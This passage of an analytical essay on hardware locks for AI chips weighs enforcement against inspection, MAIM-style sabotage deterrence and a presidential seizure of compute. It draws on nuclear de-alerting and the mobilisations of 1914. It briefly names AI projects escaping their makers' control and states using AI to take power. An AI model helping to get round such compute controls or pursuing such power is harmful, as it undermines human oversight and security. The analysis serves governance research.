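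Aarne and Petrie also say that cooperation is stable whatever the first mover's odds if P(doom) is above 1/U(W), but their own formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W). If breaking the agreement first makes victory certain, P(W|D) is 1 and cooperation is stable when U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1. With U(W) at 1.5, the correct threshold is one third rather than two thirds, so agreements are safer than the paper states. The two thresholds are equal when U(W) is 2. Above that, the paper makes agreements look safer than they are. With U(W) at 4, for example, P(doom) would have to be above 75 per cent, not 25.

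The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on P(W|D) in their main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. This change is fairly small, and they are probably right that such refinements would not overturn the general result.

A larger omission is the fear of being cheated. The model covers only a state deciding whether to cheat on a partner that it expects to comply, but a state may also cheat because it expects the other side to. Let f be the chance that the other side will break the agreement first if this side waits. Breaking it now is worth 1.35 × P(W|D), where 1.35 is 1.5 × 0.9. Waiting is worth 1 if the other side complies and 1.35 × (1 − P(W|D)) if it doesn't. If moving first wins 55 per cent of the time, breaking the agreement is worth 0.74 and being second is worth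 0.61, so a state does better to wait unless f is above 66 per cent. If moving first wins 65 per cent of the time, breaking the agreement is worth 0.88 and being second is worth 0.47, so a state does better to wait only if f is below 23 per cent.

| Chance that the first mover wins | Highest chance of being cheated at which a state still waits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 55% | 66% |
| 60% | 41% |
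| 65% | 23% |
| 70% | 9% |

These first-mover advantages are all below 74 per cent, so they pass Aarne and Petrie's test. But an agreement is not very reassuring if it would collapse when either side saw a one-in-ten chance of betrayal. Powell's 50 per cent threshold for a crisis between two nuclear powers suggests a stricter test, in which each side must be willing to keep the agreement even at a 50 per cent risk of being cheated. Mutual fear should not undo an agreement that passes this test. With these numbers, an agreement passes if the first mover wins no more than about 58 per cent of the time.

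### Why inspection may be more stable than a lock

Any lock should therefore be judged mainly by how large a lead it gives to whoever escapes it first. Aarne and Petrie compare enforced rules with an agreement based only on verification, in which chips report what they are doing but nothing stops them from doing something else. If one state abandoned such an agreement overnight, the other side could abandon it just as fast, so neither would gain much of a lead and P(W|D) would stay near one half.

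Under an enforced lock, a state might spend years secretly preparing to unlock its own chips. When it unlocked them, its rivals would still need time to free theirs. If the state was also a keyholder, it could refuse to sign for everyone else and turn its lead into a near-monopoly. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable than enforcement, provided it addressed the dangers that led to the agreement. They add that the possibility of being left so far behind might keep important states from accepting enforced rules at all.

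For example, if the first mover won 55 per cent of the time under verification and 70 per cent under a lock, each side would tolerate a 66 per cent risk of betrayal under verification but only a 9 per cent risk under the lock.

Aarne and Petrie also give the main argument for locks, which is that an agreement without enforcement leaves all the parties with huge amounts of unrestricted compute. If it failed, they could all turn to forbidden work at once, and the race would be faster and more dangerous than if they first had to unlock their chips. This danger makes failure less likely. If it raised P(doom) to 0.2, a state with a 55 per cent chance of winning would tolerate a 74 per cent risk of betrayal instead of 66 per cent. But failure would be worse. An inspection agreement with a 10 per cent chance of collapsing into a race with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe is as dangerous as a lock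 with a 20 per cent chance of collapsing into a race with a 10 per cent risk.

They would also prefer enforced rules if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking an agreement, before anyone could respond. In April 2025 they did not consider this plausible between great powers. A seizure of power inside one country comes closer to this scenario, because a few hours may decide the outcome and the president's opponents have no locked chips of their own to release in response. Courts, officials and strikers need time to act, which a lock provides and inspection alone does not. But inspection can catch the preparations early, and in the earlier calculation even a modest chance of detection was enough to change most leaders' minds. The case for a domestic lock is therefore stronger than for an international one, but a domestic lock also needs inspectors.

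### Would rivals attack?

Besides withholding a signature, foreign governments could stop an AI project by sabotaging it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of sabotage already deters states from trying to dominate the world through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could retaliate and destroy the other. A state that raced for a decisive lead would have to expect rivals to disable its project. Rivals might start with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. They would have a reason to act whether they expected the project to succeed or to escape its makers' control.

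Such a threat creates its own window. A state could try to protect its data centres by building them underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened. They recommend that states agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

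Locks could preserve the same mutual vulnerability at less risk. Hendrycks and colleagues list joint off-switches among the measures that would make MAIM more stable, and Aarne and Petrie describe mutual vetoes over compute as a less destructive version of the same idea. A worried state that might otherwise have launched missiles could instead refuse to renew a licence. However, this works only while the lock is intact. A state that saw its rival breaking the lock would have to fall back on sabotage or force, and would know it had little time.

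Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat behind MAIM is credible. He had already criticised the idea with two colleagues at RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point in a rival's progress at which to attack, so each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might easily misread what it saw. A lock would partly solve this second problem, because inspectors can recognise an opened enclosure more easily than a scientific breakthrough. But a clear trigger may push governments to respond before they know whether the breach was an accident.

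In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, might lead to a preventive war. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and they think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. RAND's published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same two findings.

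According to passages from the RAND version quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the risk depends on the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict is coming anyway. The risk is highest if they believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. This closely matches Powell's condition for preventive war, which is a large, fast shift in power that no promise can offset.

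If Burdette and Demelash are right about monopolies, the state most likely to attack also has the least reason to accept a lock. Aarne and Petrie's model also implies that a leading state may be hard to persuade. If it had an 80 per cent chance of winning a race and valued winning 1.5 times as much as an equal agreement, it would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to make joining worthwhile, but it would have to offer them before the leader's advantage grew.

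Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response from the US government, which would have meant bypassing its usual processes. Officials who share that belief would want to skip a multi-party lock, and a president with private motives could use the same argument to skip it. Influential people in China may feel less urgency. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reports that a larger share of them than of their US counterparts appear to doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence, and Mazarr thinks Chinese experts do not yet expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Both governments have so far responded to limits on AI chips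 mainly through trade and industrial policy.

Researchers who see war as a danger disagree about whether data centres should be easy to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want them exposed, so that no state can safely race ahead. Mazarr and the RAND researchers whom Clark quotes want them dispersed and hardened, so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience and does not try to slow progress. Dispersal would both help and hinder a lock against power grabs. A president would have to capture more buildings, but inspectors would have more to watch, and an undeclared building would be harder to notice among hundreds.

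A powerful state could also try to remove the motive for attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This is a severe form of the commitment problem. US intentions might also change if new people took office or overwhelming power came to look attainable. Spending money to show good faith would prove little, since an aggressive government would have at least as much reason to spend it if doing so protected it from attack until it was strong enough to do as it liked.

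Patell and Guest see more promise in measures that would hurt a government only if it broke its word. They also point out that restraint does not have to be perfectly credible. If rivals doubt that AI can give anyone such power, or that the United States wants to use it against them, modest reassurance could be enough. But they warn that some gestures might backfire. For example, new rules for secret AI weapons programmes could lead rivals to think that such weapons were close.

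One of Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals is to keep a large number of American chips in a country that the United States does not control. American users would work on them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitments. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept this today, and they acknowledge that a much stronger United States might take the chips back by force. They offer a partial answer: the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw the United States attack another country, so the United States would have to strike both at once. That would make the attack harder, but it would also give both sides a reason to hurry in a crisis. A host that feared a raid might destroy the chips too soon, and the United States, expecting this, might raid earlier.

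## Taking nuclear weapons off alert, and the fear of a race to restore it

Governments have decades of experience with delay safeguards on nuclear weapons. The most disputed is de-alerting, which lengthens the time between a decision to launch and the launch itself, from minutes to hours, days or months. Its supporters want to prevent a nuclear war from starting by mistake. Its critics fear that in a crisis both sides would rush to make their weapons usable again, and that the side that finished first could destroy the other's weapons before they were ready. A government that starts breaking a compute lock at the first sign of trouble poses much the same problem, but strategists have studied the nuclear version in far more detail.

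*Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, estimated that four countries had about 1,940 warheads ready for use at short notice. Most belonged to the United States and Russia, which could launch theirs within minutes. One reason for this readiness is that missiles in fixed silos are easy to find and hit. If satellites or radar detect an attack, a president can fire the silo missiles before the enemy warheads arrive, which strategists call launch on warning. According to a group quoted in the study, which included James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, warning crews may have three minutes to judge whether an attack is real, commanders may have 30 seconds to brief the president, and the president has at most 12 minutes to decide.

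On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway. Norway had notified the Russian authorities weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice on. Karas (2001), in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, recounts that President Boris Yeltsin learned within minutes that the rocket might be an American submarine missile. A few minutes later, the military worked out that it was harmless. Bailey and Barish (1998), in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, note that some people thought the system had worked as it should. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, uses the political scientist Scott Sagan's phrase "the catch 22 of close calls" for the difficulty of telling whether a false alarm that ends well shows that the safeguards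 work or only good luck so far.

Supporters of de-alerting also want it to stop officers from launching missiles without orders, since a slower launch would give the central authorities more time to regain control. Karas thinks such a launch is unlikely, and adds that rebels might even find it easier to take weapons that are in storage, out of the high command's sight.

### Ways to slow a launch

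The length of the delay depends mostly on what engineers remove and how far away they put it. The table's figures for stored warheads come from Karas. The rest come from Bailey and Barish, who oppose these measures.

| Measure | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Aim missiles at the open ocean | Minutes | Crews can quickly reload the real targets |
| Remove batteries or install safety switches | Hours | Inspectors could hardly verify it |
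| Block the silo lids with heavy objects | Possibly very little | Explosives could clear the lids |
| Store warheads away from their missiles | Hours to days for one missile, weeks to months for tens or hundreds | The stores become targets |
| Keep submarine launch codes ashore | However long it takes to send them over slow radio links | After an attack, the codes might not arrive |

Governments have already tried some de-alerting. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American strategic bombers off alert and ordered short-range nuclear weapons off ships and submarines, and the Soviet Union took similar steps. NATO lengthened the readiness time of its nuclear-capable aircraft from minutes to weeks in 1995, and to months in 2002. Britain announced in 1998 that its patrolling submarine would normally need days of notice to fire.

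Kristensen and McKinzie point out that officials had warned of races to restore readiness, but that none occurred. About two years before Bush's decision, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that loading nuclear weapons onto ships in a tense period could send an exaggerated signal. He later carried out the order to unload them.

This record is weaker evidence than it looks. As Ford argues, it is easy to de-alert weapons that a military no longer needs, and both countries kept powerful missile forces on alert throughout. No confrontation between them in those years came close to a nuclear crisis, so a race to restore alert had little chance to start.

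### The race to restore readiness

The objection is most serious if both sides take everything off alert. Suppose two states store all their warheads away from their missiles, and each needs 48 hours to put them back. A dispute between them escalates. Neither wants war, but each knows it could not retaliate for the first two days of one, so one state begins remounting warheads as a precaution. The other sees lorries at the silos, cannot tell whether this is a precaution or preparation for an attack, and begins remounting its own 12 hours later. The first state will therefore have working missiles for 12 hours before the second does, and a missile needs only about half an hour to reach its target. Both states can foresee this, so each has a reason to start before any dispute escalates.

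The length of the dangerous gap follows from three quantities. Let T₁ and T₂ be the times that the first and second state need to restore readiness, and d the time that the second takes to notice and respond. The gap is then

d + (T₂ − T₁).

If both states need 48 hours and d is 12 hours, the gap is 12 hours. If the first state has secretly practised until it needs only 30 hours, the gap grows to 30 hours. When both states need the same time, a six-month lock leaves the same 12-hour gap as a two-day lock. But a longer job lets one side gain more time by becoming faster. Being 10 per cent faster saves about five hours on a 48-hour job and 18 days on a six-month one.

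Karas proposes criteria for a stable scheme that would keep both parts of this sum small. Both sides should need about the same time to restore readiness, and each should be able to see what the other is doing. The scheme should also be affordable, leave enough weapons that could survive an attack, and not interfere with treaty negotiations. Karas could not find a measure that convincingly met all of these criteria. Ford explains that if each side can see the other restoring readiness, the race starts promptly, but if neither can, each has more reason to cheat. In the worst case, both secretly keep some weapons on alert and each believes that the other has none.

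Bailey and Barish expect the race to restore alert to begin in peacetime, with each country practising faster ways to ready its forces and perhaps compromising safety. They also see the opposite danger, that a government might hesitate to restore readiness because it knows how provocative this would look, and so remain an easy target. A compute lock could create both problems. A government with a real emergency, for instance, might delay breaking the lock for fear of looking like a plotter.

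Official reviews reached similar conclusions. In 1998, the British government rejected storing warheads ashore, partly because this could force it into earlier and hastier decisions if relations worsened. Barack Obama promised during his 2008 campaign to work with Russia to take nuclear weapons off "hair-trigger alert". But his administration concluded in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review that lower alert rates could make a crisis less stable, because an adversary might attack before the United States had finished restoring them. The administration kept nearly all land-based long-range missiles on alert and many missile submarines at sea, and left the bombers off alert.

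Karas acknowledges that a delay could calm a crisis. Like Fearon, he imagines two gunslingers, but his have left their guns with the barkeeper. They can still collect the guns and fight outside, but by then they will have had time to consider how angry they really are. The delay helps only if both get their guns back at about the same time.

### What the winner could gain

A head start is worth little if the other side can still retaliate. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, so a country that has some can lose every silo and still destroy its attacker's cities. Kristensen and McKinzie cite a 2012 US Defense Department report that concluded Russia could not prevent American retaliation, mainly because of the submarines, even if it struck first with forces far above treaty limits. They argue that submarines need to stay hidden but don't need to be on alert. Britain already operates this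 way, with a submarine that carries its warheads on patrol but takes days to fire. Bailey and Barish object that if a part is removed to delay launch, the submarine must either return to port for it, where it can no longer hide, or keep it on board, which delays the launch only slightly. They are right about missing parts, but Britain's delay seems to depend on the crew's normal state of readiness.

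Later estimates support the view that a first strike would fail. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* estimates that roughly 990 to 1,500 US warheads and 450 to 1,240 Russian warheads would survive. Russia's lower range matters for alert policy. Karas cites reports from the late 1990s that only two Russian missile submarines were regularly at sea, and notes that those in port were vulnerable. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argues that cutting the missiles on high alert to about 500 warheads a side would not reduce the risk of an accident, because Russian forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike.

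Blair, Esin and colleagues (2011), in *One Hundred Nuclear Wars*, used computer simulations of nuclear exchanges between the United States and Russia to test whether the two countries could deter each other with nothing on alert. Bruce Blair was a prominent advocate of de-alerting. His co-authors included Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked at a research centre of the Russian General Staff, and Victor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces. The team divided each country's weapons into two groups. The first group was single-warhead missiles in silos, which crews could make ready in hours by going back into the silos and activating the launch circuits. The second group was submarines, mobile missiles and missiles with several warheads, which would take days to weeks to make ready.

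*Smaller and Safer* (2010), an earlier summary by the same team, describes the simulation in more detail. The team used public estimates of the weapons' number, accuracy, explosive power, reliability and vulnerability. Because these estimates were uncertain, they ran the simulation at least 100 times for each combination. The attacker secretly readies its first group and fires at the victim's first group. The victim fires its surviving missiles at the attacker's cities. Both sides then hurry to ready their second groups, at a pace that varies randomly, and the attacker tries to hit the victim's second group before it is ready. Any weapons that remain can strike more cities.

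With 1,000 warheads on each side, or even 500, the attacker faced retaliation against more than 100 cities. With 1,000 warheads each, missile defences did not change the conclusion as long as neither side had more than 100 interceptors. Blair and colleagues contrast this finding with the 2010 review, and say that properly designed de-alerting gives neither side a reason to restore readiness early and attack.

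The result depends largely on each missile carrying only one warhead. In an illustrative case, each side has 200 such missiles, and an attacker must fire two at each silo to have a 95 per cent chance of destroying it. By firing all 200 at 100 silos, the attacker destroys about 95 missiles. Although it won the race, the attacker now has no missiles left, while the victim has about 105.

Kristensen and McKinzie consider a much less stable arrangement, in which each side has ten missiles with ten warheads each. An attacker could fire two warheads at every enemy silo using only two missiles, keeping 80 warheads in reserve. Even so, if each silo has a 5 per cent chance of surviving, there is a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one survives, and its missile could destroy ten cities.

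That calculation assumes that the silos survive or fail independently. If the victim had kept all its warheads at two sites, each with the same 5 per cent chance of surviving, the chance of any retaliation would fall to about 10 per cent. A badly designed lock can therefore put the weapons in more danger.

The UNIDIR study also estimated what would happen to the real forces of 2012.

| | United States | Russia |
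|---|---|---|
| Warheads on alert | 921 | 893 |
| Warheads needed to attack the other side's nuclear forces | 516 | 943 |
| Warheads left to retaliate if alert forces launch on warning | 921 | 893 |
| Warheads left to retaliate if all forces are off alert | 88 | 37 |

Taking all nuclear weapons off alert would cut Russia's retaliation by about 96 per cent and America's by about 90 per cent. Those figures would alarm a planner who wanted to destroy the enemy's forces. But Kristensen and McKinzie calculate that 37 Russian warheads on American cities could cause more than 115 million casualties. That is about three million per warhead, which seems high, but even a tenth of the total would be a catastrophe no sane leader would risk.

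The disagreement is therefore largely about how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Blair and colleagues think the certainty of losing ten cities would deter either country. They also report that the planners behind the 2010 New START treaty assumed a country must be able to strike 150 to 300 urban targets. Retaliation against "more than 100 cities" easily meets the first standard but might not meet the second. The smaller standard seems more believable, but it rests on a judgement about how frightened leaders behave, which no simulation can settle.

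The claim that neither side has a reason to restore readiness also goes too far. In the simulation, the second group is quite vulnerable in its normal state and much safer once submarines have gone to sea and mobile missiles have left their bases. A government that expected an attack would surely want to move them. Blair and colleagues can reply that the first group deters an attack on its own, but a nervous government might not want to rely on one type of missile. Missiles that survive an attack also need commanders who can order their launch, and Blair's earlier work, as Ford describes it, held that command networks were more likely to fail after an attack than the weapons themselves.

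Another reply is that countries can also race when their forces are already on alert. Both countries already plan to send out more submarines, disperse bombers and load extra warheads in a crisis, and the United States did many of these things during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kristensen and McKinzie prefer a race that takes three months to one that takes three hours. Sceptics can answer that a country with some weapons always ready has less need to join such a race. Blair himself wrote, in a passage Ford quotes, that alert forces already in place could provide "ballast" while others became ready.

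The two sides might also be able to restore readiness in stages. Kristensen and McKinzie propose taking weapons off alert this way, beginning with two thirds of America's land-based missiles and one ageing type of Russian missile. This would leave 660 American and 700 Russian warheads on alert while inspectors gained experience. To restore readiness, each side could return a tenth of its missiles to alert and then wait for inspectors to confirm that the other had kept pace, so that neither could get far ahead. But the scheme would need inspectors most in a crisis, when Bailey and Barish expect governments to treat them as enemy agents and restrict their access.

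### Two kinds of decision time

According to Ford, both camps want to give leaders more time to decide, but disagree about when they lose it. Supporters of de-alerting worry about the minutes between a warning and when missiles would land, while sceptics worry about the days or weeks before that, when a leader is deciding whether to do something that could convince the other side that an attack is coming.

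Taking missiles off alert gives a leader more time to discover a false alarm, but may force an earlier decision about whether to prepare to fire. Suppose a crisis lasts ten days and restoring readiness takes four. A leader with missiles on alert can negotiate for all ten days without touching them, but a false alarm on any of those days may leave ten minutes to decide whether to fire. A leader whose missiles are off alert can't fire in the first few days, and so has time to discover that an alarm is false. But to be ready by day ten, this leader must start restoring readiness by day six, when a settlement may still be possible. The mobilisations of 1914 are the usual precedent for such early decisions.

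Which loss matters more depends on which danger is more likely. Ford calls deliberate escalation a Type A risk and accidents a Type B risk, and notes that sensible people on both sides take both risks seriously. Locks on chips involve the same trade-off, since they can also push a legitimate government to decide early.

Ford would rather reduce the pressure to launch quickly than make a quick launch impossible. He recommends missile defences and command systems that can survive an attack, so that a president could safely wait for proof. The missile defences are harder to accept than the command systems. According to Blair and colleagues, Russia would strongly oppose more than 100 American interceptors, because a large defence might stop the few missiles Russia had left after a first strike. Defences that let one government wait could therefore make the other more nervous.

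### Codes, and leaders who might not survive to send them

Permissive action links delay a launch in a different way, by preventing a crew from arming a weapon without a code from higher command. President John F. Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which allied forces held. The links make theft and disobedience much less dangerous, but a crew cannot arm its weapon if everyone who knows the code is dead or out of contact.

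Until 1997, as Karas explains, the crews of American missile submarines could technically launch without overcoming any lock controlled from outside the vessel. The Navy then added a second authorisation. It makes sense that submarines were late to get such a control, because messages reach them slowly at depth and an attack might destroy the transmitters.

A leader who fears being cut off can send out the codes early or give subordinates advance permission to fire. In the late 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president. Karas thinks that in an international crisis, Russian leaders might similarly give more people the ability to launch. This would create more opportunities for an unauthorised launch when the target country would be most likely to mistake it for a deliberate attack. Ford repeats a story that Curtis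 LeMay, who led America's nuclear bombers, once told an advisory committee he might order a pre-emptive strike himself if he thought a Soviet attack was coming.

Choosing a quorum involves the same trade-off. Suppose a lock has five keyholders. In an emergency, each has a 70 per cent chance of being reachable in time. A plotter has a 10 per cent chance of coercing or tricking each one. If these chances are independent, the size of the quorum has the following effects.

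| Keyholders who must agree | Chance of opening the lock in an emergency | Chance that a plotter can open it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.8% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 97% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 53% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 0.001% |

A government that expects war will look mainly at the middle column and ask for a smaller quorum, which is a form of advance delegation. Reducing the quorum from three to two raises the chance of opening the lock in an emergency by 13 percentage points, but it also makes a plotter about ten times as likely to succeed. If all five keyholders work in the same capital, the chances are not independent, because one bomb or one night of arrests could remove them all. Spreading them across several countries would help, as long as they could still communicate.

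### How strong is the pressure to use weapons before losing them?

Fear of losing weapons is a good reason to use them only if using them would limit the damage and an enemy attack is likely enough. Suppose a leader expects to suffer damage F after launching first, S after being attacked first, and none if neither side attacks. If the leader thinks the enemy will attack with probability q, launching is the less bad choice only if q is greater than F/S. If launching first would reduce the damage from 100 to 90, the leader would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an attack; if it would reduce the damage to 50, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Two large nuclear powers with submarines at sea can't limit the damage much, so the pressure on either to launch first should be weak.

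Military planners have nevertheless felt pressure to launch early. General Lee Butler, a former head of US Strategic Command whom Karas quotes, described planners who were ordered to destroy 80 per cent of the enemy's nuclear forces and found that they could not do so if the president waited out an attack. They devised a procedure that, in Butler's words, "powerfully biased the president's decision process" towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Much of the pressure came from their orders, which required far more surviving weapons than deterrence did. The strategist Herman Kahn doubted that leaders would act so quickly. He suspected that many schemes for rapid reaction were a façade, because they made accidental war so much more likely.

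A country can often protect its vulnerable weapons without firing them. Karas points out that bombers can take off, mobile missiles can leave their garrisons and submarines can put to sea. These moves may frighten the other side, but they also reduce the pressure to launch.

The pressure to act early is worse with chips because the likely punishment is milder. A leader who launches a nuclear missile can expect nuclear retaliation, while a president who seizes a data centre can expect sanctions, strikes and perhaps prison. Suppose the president would lose 20 units of value by seizing the chips and 100 by losing access to them for good. By the same calculation, seizure becomes the better choice once the chance of losing access passes 20 per cent. Doubts about use-it-or-lose-it pressure between nuclear powers therefore offer little reassurance about locked chips.

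### Alert policy since 2010

The United States has largely kept to its 2010 decision. In 2013, Obama told the Defense Department to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack, but to keep the ability to do it. The Trump administration's 2018 review again rejected de-alerting land-based missiles because the country might have to rush to restore readiness in a crisis. The Biden administration kept the missiles on daily alert in 2022 but denied that this was a hair trigger. Congress has also repeatedly barred spending on lowering their alert level.

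Verification has become harder. New START inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Kristensen and McKinzie warned in 2012 that alert forces might push a smaller nuclear power to put its own weapons on alert. China has since built hundreds of missile silos, and Pentagon reports describe it as moving towards launch on warning, though possibly for other reasons. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) describes traditional American nuclear strategy as fundamentally sound but recommends new capabilities to support it.

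### When opening a lock leaves its owner exposed

The nuclear debate suggests that a long delay is fairly safe if nobody can exploit it. Britain can accept days of delay because an enemy would struggle to find its submarine in that time. A country with all its warheads in two known stores would be in danger even if it could remount them in an afternoon.

A government trying to break a lock on its chips would be more like the country with two stores. Its data centres are easy to find, and the keyholders can let the licence lapse while it is still working on the lock. The nearest equivalent of a missile submarine would be a hidden stock of unlocked chips. But the submarine is stabilising because it is useful only for deterring an attack, whereas the hidden chips could help a president take power. Keyholders would therefore have to make waiting safer by other means, such as a baseline ruleset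 for essential services.

The gap formula also gives different results for rivals abroad and opponents at home. A twelve-hour lead could be decisive with missiles, but it would give a state little advantage in training a new AI model, which can take months. Two rival states might therefore tolerate a difference of a few days in how fast they could unlock their chips. At home, where the president's opponents have no chips to unlock, how soon inspectors notice the first opened enclosure matters much more.

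## The mobilisations of July 1914

How soon the other side noticed preparations for war also mattered in July 1914. Russia needed longer than Germany to mobilise, so it began preparing early and tried to hide it. German intelligence detected the preparations within two days, and the two countries were at war a week after the first Russian orders. Strategists have often used the crisis as a warning about forces that are slow to prepare, but historians still disagree about whether slow preparation helped cause the war.

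### Why Germany needed Russia to be slow

The large European armies were much smaller in peacetime than in war. To mobilise, a government called up its reservists, equipped them and sent them to the frontier by train, following timetables that staff officers had drawn up in advance. An army could multiply its strength this way in about two weeks. Mobilising was not an act of war, and in principle a mobilised army could wait at the frontier while diplomats talked.

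Russia's reservists had farther to travel, on a poorer transport network. Between 1909 and 1912 the war ministry also moved 128 infantry battalions from the border to the interior. *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (Sergeev 2014) gives figures showing how far behind Russia was and how quickly it was catching up.

| Army | Days needed to mobilise |
|---|---|
| Russia, by a German estimate of 1906 | 30 |
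| Russia, by its own calculation in 1911 | 16–18 |
| Russia, by its own calculation in 1913 | 13–15 |
| Russian troops coming from the Caucasus and Central Asia | 40 |
| Austria-Hungary | 16 |
| Germany, against Russia | 12 |

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and could not match both. Under the Schlieffen Plan, most of the German army would go west through Belgium to defeat France while a small force guarded the east. The plan allowed six weeks for this, according to *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia* (Sass, 2014). Russia's most distant troops would take about as long to arrive. But the nearest ones would be ready only a few days after the Germans, and from 1912 Russian planners intended to attack before mobilisation was complete. One of them thought Russia would have about 60 days to act in East Prussia while the main German army was busy in France.

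The Russian army was also growing. In early July 1914 the tsar gave final approval to a programme that would enlarge it by 40 per cent over four years (Van Evera 1984, *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*). New railways in Poland would bring troops to the border sooner. Germany's foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that in May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, had urged him to provoke a war soon. Moltke thought Germany could still win, but did not know how it would win in two or three years. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, later admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense". Germany's leaders therefore felt they had a deadline, partly because Russia was getting faster at moving troops to the border.

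### From the first secret orders to the declaration of war

On 23 July, after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands. The next day the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told the cabinet that Serbia could hardly accept them, according to the meeting's journal (*Russian Memorandum of Advice to Serbia*, 1914, World War I Document Archive). Russia's leaders therefore knew that Austria might soon attack Serbia. They also expected Germany to join in if Russia fought Austria.

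A Russian regulation of March 1913 created a preparatory period before mobilisation, in which the army could take early steps such as recalling troops from manoeuvres. Sergeev explains that the ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs first had to agree that war was inevitable. An emergency cabinet meeting would then consider their decision, and the tsar would have to approve it. This resembles a lock with several keyholders, but all of them belonged to the same government. In July 1914, the first orders went out the day after the cabinet met.

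The orders went out by telegraph between 4 p.m. on 25 July and 3.26 a.m. on 26 July. The Russians wanted secrecy partly because they feared their enemies were also preparing in secret. In 1912, Austria had mobilised troops near the Russian border without Russian intelligence noticing. Sazonov also believed that Germany could quietly call up many reservists by sending them personal notices. A Russian document from November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm the enemy while preparations went ahead.

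The French had similar fears and began quiet preparations on 25 July. Their commander, Joseph Joffre, later warned the cabinet that once Germany had begun preparing, France would lose 10 to 12 miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists.

| Step | When it began | When Germany found out |
|---|---|---|
| Russian preparatory measures | Afternoon of 25 July | First reports early on 26 July; intelligence officers were sure by 4 p.m. on 27 July |
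| French preparatory measures | 25 July | Roughly two days later |
| Russian general mobilisation | 6 p.m. on 30 July | Rumours late that night; confirmation at 11.45 a.m. on 31 July |

By the 1913 figures, Germany's army would be ready only one to three days before Russia's nearest troops. A secret two-day head start could have erased most of that lead if Russia had been mobilising fully. The preparatory measures were more limited and saved less time.

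On 28 July, Austria declared war on Serbia. Moltke wrote that day that Germany's military position was worsening daily because its likely opponents were preparing at their leisure. Russia announced that it would mobilise on 29 July against Austria alone. Sazonov hoped to put pressure on Austria and avoid falling behind its preparations. But the Russian generals had no plan for a partial mobilisation, and they warned that improvising one would disrupt the railway timetables and prevent a general mobilisation later. Van Evera suspects that they exaggerated because they thought it too dangerous to leave the German border open.

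On the evening of 29 July, an order for general mobilisation was ready to go out, but the tsar replaced it with a partial one, hoping for a helpful reply from Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany. Bethmann also changed course that night. German leaders had thought that Russia was bluffing, writes Marc Trachtenberg in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a debate among historians and political scientists. News of the partial mobilisation persuaded Bethmann that it wasn't, and at 3 a.m. on 30 July he demanded that Austria accept a negotiated settlement.

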